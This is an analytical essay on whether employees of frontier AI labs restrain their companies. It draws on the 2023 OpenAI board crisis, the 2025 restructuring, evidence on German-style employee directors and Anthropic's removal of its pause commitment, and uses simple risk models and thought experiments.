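Suppose an employee values working at an intact OpenAI (V) at 100. The value of leaving (M) might be 30 if colleagues would scatter to different companies, so the employee stays if they expect more than 30% of colleagues to stay. Microsoft offered to take the whole team, with Altman in charge. If that offer raises M to 80, the employee stays only if they expect more than 80% of colleagues to stay. All 770 employees could then leave, even though each would have preferred an intact OpenAI to Microsoft.

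Toner testified that Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave much more credible and "changed the calculus" for the board. The directors seem to have been ready for ordinary resignations. Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted to keep him from controlling artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI OpenAI was trying to build. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft together, Altman would have led the same people towards the same goal at a company with no duty to put safety first. The board could still have dissolved OpenAI, but that would no longer have stopped the work.

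This is also why the signers could win even if they were bluffing. The directors could only find out whether the signers would go to Microsoft by risking the outcome they themselves most wanted to avoid.

### A hard case for faith in the staff

Nearly all of OpenAI's engineers sided against the directors whose job was to restrain the company. The signers included safety researchers, including Sutskever, who then co-led OpenAI's main project on keeping very capable AI under human control. This is a problem for the view that AI engineers will restrain their employers.

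One answer is that OpenAI's staff never faced a choice about safety, which the board's announcement didn't mention. Taylor later said that a law firm's review had found the dismissal was not based on concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI never published a full report of that review, and McCauley's testimony about GPT-4 Turbo makes it hard to treat safety as irrelevant. But employees had seen neither the review's findings nor the testimony in November 2023. The episode is therefore poor evidence of what they would have done if the board had shown them that a safety review had been skipped and asked for their support.

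The letter's outcome is harder to excuse. Nadella told the court that he had mostly proposed general business leaders for the new board because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". Campbell was concerned that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. OpenAI disbanded both of its long-term safety teams in 2024, and about half of Campbell's team left the company. The letter did not cause all of this, but the signers had removed the directors most likely to object.

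OpenAI's staff had used the same threat years earlier for a more cautious purpose. Executives had discussed a plan to make governments compete to fund the company. One employee summed it up as asking whether to sell the technology to Vladimir Putin. The executives dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting, according to a New Yorker investigation that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Brockman says the idea was never serious. Page Hedley, a policy adviser at the time, thought Altman had given more weight to the prospect of losing staff than to the danger of a war between great powers.

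In that case, employees understood the plan and could stop it without harming the company. In 2023 they didn't know what Altman was accused of doing, and they could have lost the company and their shares by backing the board.

### The quiet change of 2025

OpenAI's staff had much more time to think about the company's change of corporate form. A plan announced in December 2024 would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The company dropped that part in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed the rest in October. Investors' returns had previously been capped, with whatever was left over promised to the nonprofit. The restructuring gave everyone ordinary shares with no cap.

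Former employees led the opposition. Goldman reported in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* that several had signed a letter warning California's attorney general of a "palpable threat" to the nonprofit's mission. In April 2025, twelve former employees also filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit. Campbell was among them, as was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers.

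The signers argued in their brief that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission, and that OpenAI's leaders had told staff so for years, partly to recruit people who might have worked elsewhere. On this account, the structure was part of what employees got in return for their work. The brief was about OpenAI's original plan, so when the company backed away from that plan in May, it met the signers' central demand, at least on paper. They said less about a nonprofit that kept its control but shared nearly all its directors with the company. According to Courthouse News, the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board but not the company's was Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee.

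Current staff are not known to have protested collectively. The clearest public objection came in October 2025 from Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, after the company sent legal demands to nonprofits that had criticised it. Achiam said this didn't seem great and that saying so might put his whole career at risk. He objected to how the company treated its critics, not to its new structure.

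The staff's silence in 2025 is weak evidence, but it helps separate some of the explanations for the 2023 letter. Unlike in 2023, nobody had to decide over a weekend, the company wasn't about to collapse, and the plan had been public for months. Employees who cared mostly about the nonprofit's authority had good reason to protest, at least until May. But investors had made billions of dollars of funding depend on the change, which gave employees who cared mostly about their equity good reason to keep quiet. Some employees will have thought the new structure was better for the mission, as Taylor testified, and others may have feared for their jobs. Even so, the silence is better evidence than the letter that money matters to the staff.

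### Elected directors and works councils

Brookings suggests that AI staff could elect a representative to their company's board, which might change how the board discusses firing a chief executive. It also proposes works councils, elected bodies that would advise executives. Anthropic's Class E shares give employees a few votes, but no frontier lab lets its staff choose a director.

Under Germany's system of codetermination, employees at larger companies elect part of the supervisory board, which appoints and can dismiss the members of the management board that runs the company. Employees elect a third of the supervisory board at companies with more than 500 staff and half of it at those with more than 2,000. Where employees elect half, the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who has a second vote to break ties, so shareholders still win if they stay united.

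A German works council deals with daily working life. Managers must keep it informed, consult it on many changes, and get its agreement on some subjects, such as working hours and software that monitors employees. It has no veto over the company's products or customers. A works council would be better for DeepMind's campaigners than union recognition in Britain, but it wouldn't let them stop a military contract.

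The best evidence on employee directors comes from a German reform. Stock corporations founded before August 1994 had to keep a third of their board seats for employees, while similar companies founded just afterwards did not if they had fewer than 500 staff. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared the two groups in a 2021 study and found that employee directors had no detectable effect on wages or on labour's share of income. Employee directors also did not discourage investment, which critics had feared, and may have increased it.

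Jäger, Schoefer and Jarkko Harju found similarly small effects in Finland, where a 1991 law gave staff a right to representation at companies with at least 150 employees. Productivity and company survival rose slightly. People were no less likely to quit, although one might expect from Hirschman's theory that a stronger voice would keep them. Interviews suggested that the representatives mainly helped managers and staff share information. In Norway, Christine Blandhol and colleagues found that people at companies with employee directors earned more, but only because those companies were larger and more unionised.

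These studies suggest that employee directors would neither ruin a lab nor transform it. But the companies studied differ a lot from AI labs, where staff own valuable shares and can find another job within days. The studies also did not measure whether employee directors made products safer. In the best-known German case, employee directors held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board while the company was fitting cars with software that cheated emissions tests. There is no evidence that these directors knew about the cheating, but their presence did not bring it to light.

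### Would a staff vote have changed either case?

Whether elected staff directors could have blocked Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in 2023 would have depended on how many seats they had. Four of the six directors voted to dismiss him. If one staff director had joined the board and voted against the dismissal, it would still have passed by four votes to three. If two had, the vote would have been tied at four each, and Altman would have kept his job. A German-style board with four outside directors and two from the staff could have dismissed him by four votes to two.

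The board lost over the weekend after the vote because the staff could leave together, and a director elected by employees would not have changed that. OpenAI already had a researcher on its board, Sutskever, who knew his colleagues well, voted for the dismissal and changed his mind within three days. A director who needed those colleagues' votes to stay on the board might have changed sides even sooner.

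An elected director could have helped earlier by warning the others that a one-line explanation would not satisfy anyone. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. A works council might have done more. It could have asked for the evidence in confidence, then held a secret ballot on whether to support the board, so that employees would not have feared being one of the 23 whose names were missing from the letter. Altman could well have won the ballot, but the directors would have learned how many employees really supported him.

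German-style employee rights would probably have made less difference to the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI had several thousand employees by then, so under German rules they would have elected half the supervisory board. But in Germany the shareholders vote on a change of legal form, not the supervisory board, and the works council's main right is to see the draft a month before the vote. Employee directors could have asked why the nonprofit was getting 26% of the company, but they would have answered to employees whose own shares stood to gain from the deal. The people who fought hardest for the nonprofit had already left OpenAI, so neither an employee director nor a works council would have represented them.

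## Safety check or separate interest: the arguments tested

OpenAI's staff have twice threatened to quit, once to stop a plan to make governments bid against each other for AI, and once to bring back a chief executive whose board did not trust him. They had real power both times, but the public is not necessarily safer as a result.

Brookings takes the optimistic view and calls lab staff society's "first line of defense and its last". Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, explains why governments might fail to restrain the labs. States rely on powerful companies in their competition with other states, so they have little incentive to hold them back. The Brookings commentary goes too far in suggesting that without the staff there may be no protection at all, since California now has a safety law and Anthropic had to suspend two models to comply with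 federal export controls. The more modest claim that engineers are a useful check on the labs has five premises:

1. Engineers see dangers early.
2. They can impose real costs on the owners.
3. They weigh safety more heavily than the owners do.
4. They can act together in time.
5. Their action lowers total risk instead of moving the work to a rival.

The check works only if all five premises are true of the same danger. If each held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about a third of cases (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The premises aren't independent, because engineers who see a danger early also have longer to organise, but the check could still fail often even if each premise were usually true.

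### Seeing a danger and making it costly to ignore

Brookings argues that the people closest to a technology know which fixes would help and which would backfire. The *Challenger* disaster is one good precedent. The night before the space shuttle broke apart in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that cold weather could stop the rubber seals from working. Their managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died.

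A frontier model is harder to judge than a rubber seal. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had spent three years measuring what AI models can do, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that "the recent pace of progress has been a shock". Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has found it very unclear how much risk its models pose, especially in biology. Engineers may also know little about what happens elsewhere in their own lab. Ivan Vendrov, who had a junior job at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023, now calls it a "massive organization with many silos and secrets" (*Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, 2026).

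Engineers still see more than outsiders, who depend on what a lab publishes. Ball (2026) points out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei has admitted Anthropic's staff are "still the ones choosing what to include and omit" in its risk reports. But to act as a check on owners, engineers must see something the owners have missed or are ignoring. That seems less likely at Anthropic, where several co-founders are researchers, than at a company whose owners never talk to the people training the models.

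The evidence that engineers can put pressure on their labs is stronger. Brookings says that lab executives privately agree their staff may be the most powerful workforce in modern history, and that a few committed employees can influence a model because building one takes many people. It also acknowledges that perhaps no single employee could stop a release, and that the leaders control the budgets.

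Owners also decide what engineers work on. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic was moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from its model-building teams to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier in the autumn. These moves probably made the company safer, but the same executives could move everyone back. Automation may also make it easier to ignore the engineers. They can still influence a model without refusing any work, for instance by choosing which tests to run or whom to hire, but an owner who dislikes the results can usually reverse those choices.

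### Do engineers care more about safety than owners do?

Brookings argues that staff hear more criticism from outside, have less pride invested in past decisions, and have less incentive to maximise the share price whatever the consequences. The OpenAI employees who gave money to candidates their president opposed fit this description, and so does Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic before his shares vested.

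The difference between Anthropic's employees and its founders is less obvious. In October 2026 Amodei answered criticism from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin by listing choices that he said had cost the company money, including strict filters on biological questions, a delay to a model called Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these choices were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

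Staff may also have learned some of their views from the owners. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report that chief executive Dario Amodei leads the workforce through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks. If employees care about safety partly because he persuaded them to, they may find it hard to notice when he is wrong about it.

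Reis doubts that company culture is this powerful, citing the ethnographer Gideon Kunda, who found that engineers at a technology company with a strong culture kept their own values. Coxon is an example. But newcomers might also care less about safety than the founders do. Former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. It is therefore safer to say that some engineers weigh safety more heavily than some owners do, and that their number probably varies by lab and year.

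### Acting in time without moving the danger elsewhere

Scientists have jointly paused dangerous work before. In July 1974, a group of leading molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to hold off on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied until the following February, when scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules. However, they had no shares in the work, and most worked in universities that could wait a few months.

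OpenAI's staff organised within a weekend in November 2023, but they were reacting to a sudden event. An AI model's abilities may instead increase a little every few weeks, with no single event to prompt action. Mowshowitz records that Chris Painter of the evaluation organisation METR worried about this "frog-boiling" effect when Anthropic gave up fixed thresholds for pausing. A public threshold can help staff organise, because everyone knows when the company has crossed it and knows that their colleagues know too. Regular risk reports give staff something to discuss, but they don't set an agreed point at which to refuse to work.

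Even a successful protest could make the world less safe if a more careless lab took the lead. Let p be the chance that a rival builds a dangerous model first, and let a and b be the chances of a disaster if the protesters' lab or the rival does so. Then:

total risk = (1 − p) × a + p × b

Suppose the two labs are equally likely to be first, so p is 50%, and the risk is 2% at the protesters' lab and 3% at the rival. Total risk is 2.5%. Engineers then win a delay that halves the risk at their own lab to 1%. If the delay raises the rival's chance of being first to 60%, total risk falls to 2.2%. If it raises that chance to 80%, total risk rises to 2.6%. The delay lowers total risk as long as the rival's chance stays below 75%.

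When Google withdrew from Project Maven, the work moved elsewhere because the Pentagon found other contractors. Work can also continue inside a lab after engineers resign, if less worried people replace them. Action at several labs avoids much of this problem. If staff at both labs in the example won delays that halved the risk, neither would gain a lead and total risk would fall to 1.25%.

Amodei answers that a leading lab can show that responsible practices work and make rivals copy them, which would lower b. He calls this a "race to the top". Mowshowitz objects that a company can lead in this way only by racing towards superintelligence, which draws others into the same race. Engineers who choose Anthropic for its safety practices may therefore be helping to make its rivals develop AI faster as well as more safely.

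### The case for a separate interest

Sociologists have long been suspicious of experts who say the public needs them to have more power. In *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977), Magali Sarfatti Larson argued that professions organise to turn scarce knowledge into income and social standing. To do this they need some control over who may sell their services, and promising to serve the public helps them win that control.

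AI engineers have no licence to defend, but they could benefit from rules that worked like one. Suppose a law required every frontier lab to employ 100 approved safety evaluators, and only 300 people in the world qualified. Five labs would need 500. The 300 could demand much higher pay and would have a financial reason to keep the standard for approval high. Their extra pay could be a rent in Sørensen's sense even if they sincerely believed in the law and their work helped prevent a disaster.

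Larson's emphasis on standing also applies to the labs. Vendrov remembers telling an Anthropic co-founder that the government would do nothing about AI until far too late. The co-founder replied that he spoke regularly to serious people in Washington, and that they trusted him. Vendrov now thinks he decided to join at that moment. Being close to powerful people may have attracted him, or he may have concluded that Anthropic could influence policy. Even Vendrov would find it hard to separate the two motives.

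The sociologist Frank Parkin used the term "dual closure" for groups that press those above them for a larger share while shutting out those below. AI engineers press the owners for more influence, but contractors rarely share in what the engineers win. Reis, who argues for AI workers as a check on companies, includes researchers and engineers but sets data annotators aside, and describes the engineers as relatively privileged. *Pacing the Frontier* is likewise a statement by employees of AI companies. Contractors, users and the general public have no vote on what such employees ask for.

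If engineers stop a useful project by mistake, the public can't vote them out, and usually can't find out who they were. This objection becomes stronger as engineers gain leverage. In 2018, employees who signed the Maven letter were trying to decide whether their company would help the armed forces of an elected government. The political philosopher David Estlund asks experts who claim authority because of what they know, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Robert Dahl argued similarly in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that deciding how much risk to accept, and for what purpose, requires moral judgement as well as technical knowledge. He did not think experts had better moral judgement than other citizens.

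One reply is that owners are no more accountable than engineers. The public didn't elect Anthropic's co-founders or Mark Zuckerberg either. Taking power from engineers would leave it with the owners unless a government or an independent body took some of it. Another reply is that refusing to work gives engineers less power than an owner has. Google's engineers could keep only their own company out of Maven, which would have been close to a veto over public policy only if no other company could have done the work.

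Eliot Freidson, another sociologist of the professions, argued both sides of this question at different times. In *Profession of Medicine* (1970), he warned that doctors who answered only to other doctors came to overrate their own knowledge and virtue. By *Professionalism* (2001), he was more worried about markets and managers, and defended professionals' right to refuse an employer's orders for the sake of the people they serve. Applied to AI engineers, the earlier book would support supervising them and the later one would support protecting their right to refuse. These aims are compatible if outsiders can overrule the engineers' technical judgement but cannot make them do the work.

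After Asilomar, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, showed how such supervision might work. Biologists had raised the alarm about DNA experiments, but some residents did not trust scientists to regulate their own research. In 1976 the city council halted certain experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents from outside the field, who had nothing to gain from the research, studied the risks. The panel decided early the next year that the research could go ahead with some extra safeguards.

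Whether engineers' demands serve a separate interest therefore depends partly on who would gain power. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI, which would give elected officials more control. OpenAI's staff got a new board in 2023, but the public got no new way to hold it to account.

### A shared interest in carrying on

Engineers and owners could also be on the same side against people who want frontier AI development to stop. Workers and companies often form such alliances. The Laborers' International Union of North America supported the Keystone XL oil pipeline alongside the company that wanted to build it and against environmental groups that fought to block it. The union could still bargain hard over wages, but its members needed the construction work.

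At a frontier lab, a permanent halt would threaten the owners' investment, the engineers' shares and a career that many engineers find fascinating. On the day of Anthropic's listing, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on AI that builds more capable AI. Amodei had argued in his September essay that failing to build the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. In November he called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* similarly distinguished wanting the option to slow down from wanting to stop.

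Mowshowitz reports that Calvin complained about Anthropic's comment, after the White House accord, that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better. The belief that safety requires being in first place is convenient for everyone at a leading lab, because it makes winning the race look like a safety measure. It may also be partly true, since a lab that falls far behind has little influence on how others build AI.

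Some engineers do not share this interest. Coxon spoke at the protest outside Anthropic. Fortune (2026) described lab employees who were asking former colleagues to consider whether to keep working on a technology that could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, took a position in between, calling the race towards self-improving AI risky and favouring both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules that might make every company do so.

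### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training or delay a release whenever its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. The policy allowed an exception if a rival had already reached the same level without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February and removed the commitment to pause. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

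GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the company kept its existing safeguards. Anthropic also added regular risk reports and a list of non-binding safety goals, and promised to match rivals' safeguards if they worked better and cost about the same. Still, the change removed the one rule that could have forced Anthropic to stop. Semafor notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

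Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, said that many colleagues could read early discussion of such a change from January 2025, and near-final drafts for at least three months before it came out. No collective letter against the change is publicly known, nor is any resignation that cited it. Lack of time or information can't explain why staff did not resist.

The safeguards researcher Mrinank Sharma resigned about two weeks before the new policy took effect, and could have seen the drafts. Global News reports that in his letter he described several interconnected crises, including bioterrorism, and said he planned to study poetry. He did not publicly connect his resignation to the policy, so his leaving is poor evidence of opposition to it.

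Several employees defended the change. The researcher Sam Bowman agreed with an outside commentator that voluntary slowdowns could no longer plausibly lead to an international agreement, and said that Anthropic had misjudged how the political environment would develop. Thomas felt "something like mourning or grief" for the spirit of the original policy but thought the new one was better. He wrote that many employees, himself included, had shown poor judgement in making the old commitments sound more certain than they were. He also asked outsiders to criticise the new policy in detail.

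Critics thought that employees had benefited from the old promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic staff had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. In his view, the promise had made working at Anthropic socially acceptable, and senior employees had since become worth at least tens of millions of dollars. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some role in recruitment. Evan Hubinger, who had once told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were very clear, replied that he had meant only that the policy stated them clearly, not that they would never change.

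If staff act as a safety check, they should have resisted the loss of a rule that could stop their employer, unless they thought the new policy was safer. Bowman and Thomas apparently thought it was. Others may have got the drafts improved in private, and outsiders would then have seen very little even if the check had worked.

The separate-interest theory predicts different reactions from two groups of employees. Most should have been relieved when the company dropped the rule, because a pause would have threatened everyone's shares. But safety researchers should have fought to keep it, as a professional group would, because it gave them the power to make the rest of the company wait for their work. They don't seem to have done so, although the new risk reports will give some of them plenty of work.

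The events best fit the view that staff and owners shared an interest in continuing development. The promise to pause helped with recruitment while a pause seemed far away, but both groups had more to lose from pausing as the models improved. The strongest alternative is the simpler explanation that staff found Anthropic's argument convincing. In the two-lab model, a pause that lets a careless rival take the lead does raise total risk, and someone with no shares could have reached the same conclusion. The employees' silence is also harder to interpret because the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic to accept its terms fell three days after the policy took effect. Employees who supported their leaders in that dispute may not have wanted to start another one.

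Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at a significant cost. Anthropic delayed training in November, which shows that it could still pause without the old rule. It may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but investors welcomed the delay, so it is hard to call it costly. Anthropic delayed training partly to guard against theft of the model weights. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for the new policy, did not think this was a good enough reason to slow down.

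### Three thought experiments

Staff and owners have rarely faced a decision in which the three theories predict clearly different behaviour. The table gives the theories' predictions for some hypothetical decisions of this kind.

| Situation | Staff are a safety check | Staff protect a separate interest | Staff and owners both want to carry on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A safety delay halves the share price | Support depends on the danger | Support depends on how many shares a person still holds | Both sides oppose it |
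| Inspectors block a training run that researchers think is safe | Staff accept it | Staff resist it | Both sides resist it |
| Inspectors approve a release that researchers think is dangerous | Staff resist it | Staff resist it | Both sides accept it |
| A rule freezes the frontier and cuts research jobs | Staff support it if it lowers risk | Staff whose jobs are at risk oppose it, even if the owners gain | Both sides oppose it |

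Suppose researchers find that their next model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that fixing the problem will take a year and halve the share price. The engineer with $6 million in shares would lose $3 million. American regulators value preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so if the delay lowered the engineer's own chance of dying in an AI disaster by one percentage point, it would be worth $130,000 to the engineer. Even an engineer who valued their own life at $100 million would gain only $1 million. Anyone who knew these figures and still supported the delay would have to care about other people's safety as well as their own.

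This is a much harder test than Anthropic's real delay, which all three theories could explain because the share price rose. A lab could run a version of it by secret ballot and compare the votes of employees who had sold most of their shares with those of similar colleagues who had not been allowed to sell. If support for the delay was equally high in both groups, money was probably not deciding how employees voted.

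Giving inspectors the power to overrule researchers would test whether staff care more about safety or about their own authority. Suppose the inspectors block a training run that the lab's researchers are confident is safe. Staff who mainly want less risk should accept some unnecessary delays in exchange for a second opinion. Staff who mainly want to protect their profession's authority would object that outsiders do not understand the work, while the owners would object to the cost.

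The theories also predict different reactions if the inspectors approve a model that the researchers consider dangerous. Staff who want to keep the final judgement for themselves should object to both the approval and the blocked run, those who put safety first only to the approval, and those who mainly want to carry on only to the blocked run. Thomas's request for criticism is a good sign, but critics can't stop a training run. It would be more revealing to ask Anthropic's staff whether the outside evaluators now working inside the company should have the power to stop one.

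A rule that reduces demand for engineers could put engineers and owners on opposite sides. Suppose governments ban all labs from training more capable models for five years. One lab has $50 billion in annual revenue and spends $20 billion on serving customers and $25 billion on research, leaving a profit of $5 billion. If the freeze cuts research spending to $5 billion and sales stay the same, profit rises to $25 billion, but the lab needs only 500 of its 2,000 researchers.

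The owners might welcome such a rule, since no rival could overtake them, although investors who had bought shares expecting better models might sell. A new hire with $1.5 million in unvested shares would probably lose both the shares and the job. If the share price rose by half, the researcher with $20 million in vested shares would gain $10 million, even if no longer needed at the lab. Financial interest alone would give that researcher reason to side with the owners and the new hire reason to oppose the rule. If the new hire supported it, that would be better evidence that engineers act as a safety check than any statement from a founder.
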